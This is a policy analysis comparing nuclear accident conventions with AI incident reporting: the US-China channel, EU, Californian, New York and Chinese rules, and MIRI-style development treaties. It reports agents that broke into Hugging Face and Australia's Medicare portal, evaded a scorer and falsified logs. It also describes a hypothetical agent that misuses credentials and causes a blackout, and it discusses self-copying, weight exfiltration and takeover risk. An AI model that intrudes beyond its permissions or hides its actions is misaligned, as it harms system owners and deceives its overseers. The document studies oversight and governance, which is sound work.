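Most of the known events happened during training or testing, often with protections switched off. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That result is preliminary and self-reported, but it is a good reason not to assume that customers' agents behave like those in ExploitGym.

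Limiting an accident regime to products on sale would still be a mistake. Such a rule would have missed the Medicare breach, and at Hugging Face it would have covered at most the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has a similar gap because it excludes research reactors. The gap would be worse for AI because developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

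### Would nuclear-style rules on diversion have helped?

A misuse ban would have covered neither incident. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability in one case and to train a better research assistant in the other, and it did not want its agents to enter either system. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A very broad ban on developing AI that can attack computers might have covered ExploitGym, but it would also have stopped developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. It would not have covered the research assistant incident, which involved a question about skin medicines.

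An international ban on stated harmful purposes would not cover careless conduct unless its drafters extended it well beyond intended harm. National law can punish recklessness or negligence where a statute provides for it. US Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee is investigating OpenAI, called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reports that Albanese sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

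Inspectors checking chips and declared purposes would have learned just as little. In June and July they would have found OpenAI's chips in their usual places, and the company could truthfully have declared that it was training and testing models. A compute threshold would not have singled out the internal model that led the attack either, because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which a record of computation would not reveal.

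OpenAI's operating records contained the useful clues. The agents generated so much traffic that the software store crashed on 4 July, which led responders to the intruders, much as unbalanced accounts helped to reveal the leak at THORP. The agents' reasoning was even more informative. OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it makes that claim after studying the attack. An outside inspector could check that a developer has such a system and responds to its alerts, though this would be a safety review, closer to INPO's work than to safeguards.

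### Would a duty like that of 1986 have required a warning?

The 1986 duty to notify covers releases that cross a border or may do so. If "release" is read as an agent's unauthorised entry into somebody else's system, the duty might have covered the Hugging Face attack because of the word "may", even though one American company's agents had entered another American company's systems. Agents with internet access and stolen credentials could have gone on to systems abroad, and Hugging Face has users in many countries. But a government that preferred to stay silent could have argued that the duty did not apply.

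The Medicare breach clearly crossed a border, but its significance is in doubt. Under the 1986 text, the United States would have decided whether some aggregate statistics and internal file names mattered to Australia. It could have cited Marles, who considered the impact minor. Albanese, who called the breach "obviously unacceptable", would have had little ground to complain.

Dutch and Swiss negotiators faced the same problem in 1986 and proposed a trigger that anyone could observe, such as an evacuation. For AI, the trigger could be an agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system in another country, whatever the damage. The duty to warn would then have arisen by 12 August, when OpenAI had identified the breach, and a prompt warning would have removed nearly all of the 29-day wait. The drawback is the number of reports this could produce. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and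 if the rule also counted failed attempts, serious cases might be hard to find among trivial ones.

Other parts of the convention would more clearly have helped. Its round-the-clock contact points would have kept the warning from sitting unread in a public mailbox for a day and a half. Its rule against withholding a report because an investigation is unfinished matches the lesson Kwon said OpenAI had learned, that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". A duty to keep reports up to date would have required someone to correct the statement about credentials.

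The convention would not have bound OpenAI directly, however, because its duties fall on governments. OpenAI would have had to tell the US government before US officials could warn Australia.

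## The US-China incident channel and national reporting laws

On 25 September 2026, the day after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, the White House said that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. The promise came at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington and is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to a notification duty. To keep the promise, each government must first learn from its own AI companies when something has gone wrong, but the laws requiring companies to report are recent and patchy.

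### What Washington and Beijing agreed

According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), but had only "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. SI is President Trump's preferred name for AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

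China's State Council published almost the same words a day later, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together. The Chinese text keeps the term "AI" and puts the next exchange in November. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Commerce Ministry added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks and had already held a first session in September. The dialogue's leaders are therefore senior and meet often, but neither runs an agency that investigates computer intrusions.

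Neither text defined an incident. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had not given a starting date for the channel or said what information each side would share.

A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), traces the idea to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. That spring, during the US-Iran conflict, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

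The commentary argues for a connection on the grounds that the September trade talks began two days after CNN's story. Neither government has linked the two, so the timing is weak evidence about why they wanted a channel. But a channel designed for runaway AI agents might not cover incidents like the near miss, in which a false report nearly sent soldiers onto another country's ship and no AI agent broke into anything.

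Trump immediately set limits on the arrangement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, "I'm not looking to open it up". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi had spoken at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control". Trump's position does not rule out a channel, because a government can warn another about an accident without slowing down or sharing its technology. But it makes it harder to send the technical details that would make a warning useful.

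### What November added

Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the countries had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

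In Bessent's account, each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This brings the plan closer to the nuclear duty, because the first warning would come from the country where the system originated, as it does after a reactor accident. But a week after the speech, EconoTimes noted, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

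Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

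Bessent's wording varied within the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both "any military decisions" and "no major military operation". The first would require a person to be involved whenever AI helped to choose a target, while the second might require only that a person approve the start of a campaign. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Other governments therefore cannot check which version Xi accepted. Under either wording, the agreement limits military use of AI and creates no duty to report accidents.

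In Shenzhen, neither side announced triggers, contact offices or deadlines for the incident channel. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

A parallel military agreement has also moved slowly. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Their officers already talk regularly, and in November they held a two-day meeting in Washington on crisis communications and another in Shanghai on unsafe encounters. But officials were still working on the memorandum that month, and disagreement within the US administration had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

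### The channel beside the 1986 convention

Reporters have compared the channel to the Cold War nuclear hotline. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a more demanding comparison because it requires countries to send a message, which a hotline only allows them to do.

| | 1986 convention | US-China channel, as officials have described it |
|---|---|---|
| Event covered | A release of radioactive material from listed kinds of facility or activity that crosses a border or may do so | "AI incidents", with no definition |
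| Threshold | Possible "radiological safety significance" for another state | "Serious", with no test |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | "Prompt" warnings, with no number of hours |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, which informs all parties | The other government, through an office neither has named |
| Content | Time, place, cause, size and likely course of the release, so far as known | Not stated |
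| Legal force | Binding treaty, though many parties have opted out of court | Political promise in two separately published statements |

The two arrangements differ less on speed and threshold than one might expect, but the negotiators of 1986 did settle what kind of event triggers the duty to warn, what the warning must contain and who must be available to receive it. A Soviet official reading that convention would at least have known that it covered a burning reactor, while an American official who learns that a company's AI agent has entered a Chinese server cannot tell from the September texts whether that is an incident.

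The channel also includes only the United States and China. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian health portal again, neither government would have promised to tell Australia.

### Three proposed triggers

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This test would cover the Medicare breach, and officials could apply it without estimating the damage. However, it could also bring in many trivial reports.

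Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to stop work because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. Limiting the channel to such cases would keep it free for important messages, but the governments would report the hospital attack only after patients were in danger. The limit would also exclude the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which gave early warning of what agents could do.

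Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Her mention of research is valuable because most known agent incidents happened in training or testing.

Sisson includes deliberate attacks, which brings misuse into the same channel as accidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had also suggested the talks might cover both uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Combining accidents and misuse makes sense for a first warning, because the victim rarely knows the cause yet. A government might also be willing to report that criminals were using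 an American model against Chinese hospitals, but it is very unlikely to report an attack that it ordered itself.

None of the three proposals clearly covers the near miss with the cargo ship. The chatbot did not enter a foreign system, the senior analyst stopped the operation before anyone was harmed, and the error occurred in ordinary military work. To cover such cases, the two governments would need another trigger, perhaps an AI error that has led one side's armed forces to begin moving against the other.

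### Why companies have to report first

The US and Chinese governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. Unlike the Soviet government, which owned the Chernobyl plant, the US government does not run OpenAI's agents. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need technical staff, either in their existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

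Several such laws already exist, in Europe, in two American states and in China.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | How fast | Is loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | As a risk to assess, but not as a reportable event in itself |
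| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, if it causes death or injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A list close to California's | 72 hours | Yes, in similar terms |
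| China, cybersecurity incident measures of 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities and in some cases the police | Cybersecurity incidents above set levels of damage | Usually 1 to 4 hours | No |

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

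The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The 1986 convention likewise provides for a short first message with more to follow.

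The Code also lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess before release, but its reporting deadlines mostly depend on harm that has occurred. The main exception is the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches, which covers a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. This is one of the few events that a misaligned system could cause by itself and that any of these laws would require a company to report before anyone got hurt.

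If OpenAI had discovered on 12 August that one of its agents had broken into a European health portal, and the breach was serious, the Code would have required a first report by 17 August, over three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. However, the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a provider could argue that it does not cover an experimental model used only for internal work. The report would go to the AI Office, and the Act sets no deadline for telling the portal's owner.

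#### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a developer's internal models as well as those on sale. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
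- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed, and the developer need not report it if it appears in a test designed to provoke it. The law names loss of control more plainly than the European rules do, but makes it reportable only after someone has been harmed, a condition that few early failures will meet.

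The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable. Nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the portal's restrictions rather than OpenAI's monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. The agents tried to fool the scorer and, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA, falsified logs to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer for the state could build a case on this, but the company could reply that it saw no materially greater risk of catastrophe.

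A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the penalty may matter less than the embarrassment. The state can choose whether to pass reports on to the federal government, and it keeps them out of the public record.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, provided the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The changes spared companies from working with two sets of definitions but removed the wording that best described a misaligned agent.

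#### China

China's shortest reporting deadlines come from general cybersecurity law. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The measures cover software defects and failures as well as attacks, so an accident can qualify. China's separate rules for generative AI services require providers to report illegal content and unlawful use by customers. These duties concern misuse more than misalignment.

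These deadlines would suit an international channel very well, but the measures seem written for the operator of a damaged network. They would work if an agent crashed a Chinese hospital's computers. It is less clear that a Chinese company would have anything to report if its agent broke into an American server and left the company's own network unharmed. China's cybersecurity standards committee warned about losing control of advanced AI in the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, but the framework creates no legal duty.

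### The missing federal duty

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report serious accidents with their models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training the largest models to share safety test results with the government, which is different from reporting accidents, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but it puts the duty on the victim, and in Australia the victim had noticed nothing.

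A warning to Beijing would therefore have to pass through several steps. Suppose an agent from a Californian company enters a Chinese power company's network, and the event somehow meets SB 53's conditions. The company may take up to 15 days to tell the state, unless lives are in immediate danger. California can then choose to inform Washington. Federal officials must decide, without a definition, whether the incident is serious enough to report, and find the right person in Beijing to tell. The company could also call the Treasury on the first day, but it would have no duty to do so.

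The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill this gap. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, four days after the White House announced the incident channel. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could do all of this without reporting a breach to the government, let alone to the foreign victim. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that violated it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

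An auditor could still help indirectly by finding incidents that a company's own staff missed, as OpenAI's staff missed the Medicare breach for 54 days. But its findings would reach Washington only if the company or a state government chose to pass them on.

### Would either government use the channel?

On an optimistic reading, such arrangements usually start with few specific requirements. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct teletype link, with no list of events that either side had to report. In 1971, with the link already working, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Bessent and He could likewise start by exchanging names and telephone numbers, then specify which events require notice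 after their first few exchanges.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, though he still saw the talks as a useful way to build confidence. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If they are right, a government that insisted on a detailed treaty would not get even a telephone line.

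On a pessimistic reading, governments will use an undefined channel only when they have little to hide. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1984, for example, did not lead the Soviet Union to warn of the Chernobyl accident. Similarly, in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

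The temptation to keep incidents secret is even stronger with AI. Suppose a Chinese laboratory learns that its agent spent a week inside an American electricity company's network and that nobody there noticed. A warning would let the company fix the vulnerability and make American officials less likely to mistake the intrusion later for preparation for war. But it would also reveal what the laboratory's best model could do and give American officials grounds for new sanctions. Bessent himself has described Chinese models as "dangerous" and said that people are using them in cyberattacks. Beijing would break no rule by staying silent.

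The channel is more likely to help when the victim has already noticed the incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A channel would at least let the victim's government ask whether the intrusion was deliberate. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a denial without evidence would do little to reassure the victim.

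The convincing evidence would be the agent's original instructions and its chain of thought. OpenAI showed such records to outside researchers only on its own premises, and a company would be far more reluctant to show them to a rival government. Triolo similarly said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

For now, the pessimistic reading fits the evidence better. The 1963 hotline connected two governments that controlled their own nuclear weapons and could expect to hear quickly if one went missing. Bessent may have a line to Beijing before he has any assurance that American AI companies will tell him about incidents. Congress could change that without China's agreement by requiring the companies to promptly tell a federal office whenever one of their agents enters someone else's system without permission.

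## Treaty drafts that cover misuse and misalignment by controlling development

A duty to report AI accidents applies only after a system has failed or is about to. Some researchers fear that the worst failure would leave nobody able to act on a report, so they want governments to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems. Their draft treaties restrict development regardless of its purpose, so one set of rules would cover both misuse and misalignment.

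### Why one regime might be enough

The fullest argument for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

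In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a treaty that limits AI capability. They reason that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI model a particular goal, so a superintelligence built with present methods could permanently take power from humanity, whether a careful company or a terrorist had trained it. If somebody did align one, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in the world. Both dangers come from the system's capability, so limiting capability reduces both. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about misalignment, but they point out that governments could support a halt simply because they fear misuse.

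They also reject waiting for warning signs, because developers cannot predict when training will produce a dangerous capability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Engineers learned from Chernobyl and modified the remaining reactors of that type, but on this view, the first comparable accident with superintelligence would leave no chance to do the same.

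An accident regime might make things worse by legitimising the activity. The Convention on Nuclear Safety assumes that countries will operate reactors, and an AI version would similarly treat advanced development as acceptable under supervision. Scher and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their claim that no regulator or standards body knows how to align advanced AI. If they are right, a favourable safety review would reassure the public without making the system safe.

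All of this assumes that alignment is nowhere near solved. Someone who thinks developers can manage misalignment with careful engineering has much less reason to accept a halt. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10%, and that no government would tolerate such odds in any other industry.

### The draft treaty published with the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty on its website, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher and colleagues published a revised version in November 2025 that keeps most of the provisions but changes the governing bodies.

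Article I forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, it also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, just as nuclear inspectors need not prove that a state wants a bomb.

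The limits apply to the number of operations used in training. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on estimates by Scher and colleagues.

| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, and the new agency may monitor or pause it | 7 days to 2 years |
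| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical systems | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden | More than 73 days |

The ceiling is low, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The EU's rules for the most capable models start at ten times that level, and California's start at a hundred times. People could still run existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

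#### Chips and research

To enforce the limits, the draft treaty would give states 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction, so that a government could not write off chips and secretly keep them. The agency would use inspectors, cameras and power measurements to monitor how chips were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify.

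Finding the chips would be harder than counting them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They still set the threshold at 16 because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the forbidden level of training compute.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also restricts research, including any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or cheaper to develop. This could restrict some safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The revised version is narrower and covers training methods that would bring general-purpose systems significantly closer to superintelligence or drastically reduce the computation needed. Officials would interview researchers and monitor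 where they worked. Scher and colleagues admit that such powers could help authoritarian governments, but they think the concentration of power that superintelligence would bring is a greater danger.

#### Inspection and force

In the book's version, an International Superintelligence Agency would run the system under a council of 15 states. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the revised version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must consent to an inspection, so each could block inspections of its own sites. This makes it easier for them to join but weakens the treaty against the two countries most able to break it. Scher and colleagues expect each to rely on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

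If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows it to take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the chips. Other members must not retaliate. The article also applies to countries outside the treaty, which would not have agreed to give up retaliation. This is a serious problem if one of them has nuclear weapons.

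Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. The strikes damaged the sites, but they are an awkward example because inspectors afterwards lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave inspectors unable to account for the surviving chips.

### What the drafters take from the NPT

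MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes Article I of the draft treaty as modelled on Article I of the NPT. The preamble follows the NPT's, and the export rules, which include a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, resemble those in Article III of the NPT. Like the NPT, a real treaty might leave the details of inspection to separate agreements.

The draft treaty also imitates the NPT's bargain. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that under the NPT the nuclear states keep their weapons and everyone else gets nuclear power in compensation. Under the draft, members could own large clusters and use them for permitted work, while non-members would lose access to the chip supply.

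The two treaties differ most in how much proliferation they can allow and still succeed. The NPT let five states keep their weapons, and four more countries have acquired them since, yet many people regard it as a success. A footnote in the If Anyone Builds It draft compares a non-member's creation of one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty as effective as the NPT would fail. The draft therefore has stricter rules on withdrawal. A state may withdraw from the NPT with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. The draft requires twelve months, during which the state must give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

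According to Scher and colleagues, earlier treaties show that such provisions are feasible but do not show that they would work for AI.

### A pause that depends on a finding of risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and offers its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Most of the proposals reviewed would regulate models trained above a compute threshold, which the paper calls an "initial filter" for finding risky models. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and governments can detect and measure it.

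The proposals agree much less about where to set the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention and sets it at 10²¹ operations. The campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Some proposals add a second threshold above which only an international laboratory could develop models. Many require evaluations of a model's dangerous capabilities, but the reviewers found that nobody yet knows how to make these tests reliable and comprehensive. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

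Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, crossing the threshold would trigger audits rather than a ban. National AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture, a concept from the nuclear industry. Governments would have to make the developer pause unless the institutes were satisfied that the model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use.

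The institutes would therefore judge the risk, and governments would enforce the pause. Unlike MIRI's draft, this treaty would let a company train a very large model if it passed the audits. The same decision would cover both misuse and misalignment, so officials could act without first determining which they faced.

The weak point is the independence of the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues want them to form an international network, but set no voting rule for when an American institute and a Chinese one disagree. Some evaluations would need security clearances that only the developer's own country could give, so a government might be judging a company it wanted to win, much as Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The treaty allows for international inspectors to reduce suspicion between states, but they could check chips and data centres more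 easily than overrule a national institute's assessment of a model.

### Red lines for uses and behaviour

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples include bans on certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and nuclear launch decisions, and on certain abilities, such as systems copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation. Another would ban developing any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

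The list covers misuse and misalignment together without relying on compute thresholds, but the bans on misaligned behaviour are harder to obey. For example, a government can decide not to let AI launch its missiles, whereas a developer can't keep its model from copying itself just by deciding to, because training may produce that behaviour against the developer's wishes. If the model does copy itself, the accident counts as a violation, which gives the developer a reason to test carefully but also a reason to hide the result. The reactor treaties avoid this problem by letting a state report an accident without admitting that it broke a rule.

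The call leaves governments to write precise rules and find ways to enforce them. Presidents Biden and Xi had already endorsed something close to one of its examples in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither that statement nor the broader understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 concerns systems that escape control.

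### Using safeguards against accidents

MIRI's draft applies the method of nuclear safeguards to AI by counting chips and operations. It does this to prevent a disaster that the developer does not want, a kind of danger that nuclear law leaves to safety rules. Scher and colleagues say explicitly that their agreement must stop people from creating superintelligence by accident.

The less engineering can do to prevent accidents, the better a safeguards-style limit works as a safety rule. Suppose engineers knew that any reactor above a certain size would eventually melt down, regardless of design or training. The only useful safety rule would then be a limit on size, which an inspector could enforce by counting fuel. MIRI believes that superintelligence is in that position today.

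The drafters occasionally borrow from nuclear safety practice. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, as a precedent for keeping officials permanently in data centres. Those officials would mainly check for forbidden training, whereas resident inspectors at a reactor check whether the plant is safe to run.

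Their conditions for ending the halt also resemble a safety regime. They suggest that governments might wait for alignment researchers to have years of successes, and for a cautious development project under global monitoring. Somebody would have to judge whether the methods worked and whether the project was cautious enough. A development ban would postpone the need for safety reviews, perhaps by decades, but would not remove it.

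### A training run just below the limit

Suppose a company wants to train an agent that repairs faults in electricity companies' computer networks. The training run will take 9 × 10²³ operations, 10% below MIRI's ceiling, and last about ten and a half days on 1,000 H100s.

Under the book's draft, the company's government reports the run in advance. The new agency can examine the code and data, but if it does not reply within 30 days, the company may begin. Inspectors confirm that the declared chips performed the declared number of operations. During training, however, the agent earns rewards for clearing faults quickly and learns that the quickest way is often to use other people's login details. Nobody notices, because every account on the practice network belongs to the company.

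A customer later asks the agent to fix a fault that starts in a neighbouring country's grid. The agent finds an old password, enters the foreign operator's network, changes a setting and causes a blackout. The agent is misaligned, since neither the company nor the customer wanted this. But the company has complied with the training limits, and the draft does not require its government to warn the neighbour. The draft's reporting duties concern chips, training runs and restricted research.

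The agency might have caught the problem earlier, because it can ask for copies of the model during training, test them and order a pause if it finds worrying behaviour. This would amount to a safety inspection, but it would reveal the problem only if a test gave the agent access to somebody else's password. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes would have to examine the model if the threshold were 10²³ operations, but not if it were 10²⁵.

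Suppose a more careful competitor trains its agent on a much wider range of networks and penalises it for using accounts without permission. The extra training brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This agent is safer, but MIRI's draft forbids it unless the agency grants an exception.

MIRI can reply that its treaty is meant to prevent extinction and that a country can recover from a blackout. A model trained with so little computation is unlikely to threaten humanity, at least with 2025 methods. The drafters also expect that several treaties would divide the work in practice. This is a fair defence of the ceiling, but other rules would have to cover the blackout.

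### Will the threshold still mean anything in three years?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after one year, produce a model as capable as one that previously took 3 × 10²⁴, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. After a little over two years, it would match a run of 10²⁵. To keep the same level of protection, governments would have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to less than one chip after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable.

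Scher and colleagues propose the research ban to slow this improvement. In an emergency, the agency's head could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days. But progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation. A small group could make another such discovery without many chips. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover. Scher and colleagues accept that delay will weaken their plan. At the average rate of improvement, a threefold margin has already been lost in the year since they wrote.

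### Systems that already exist

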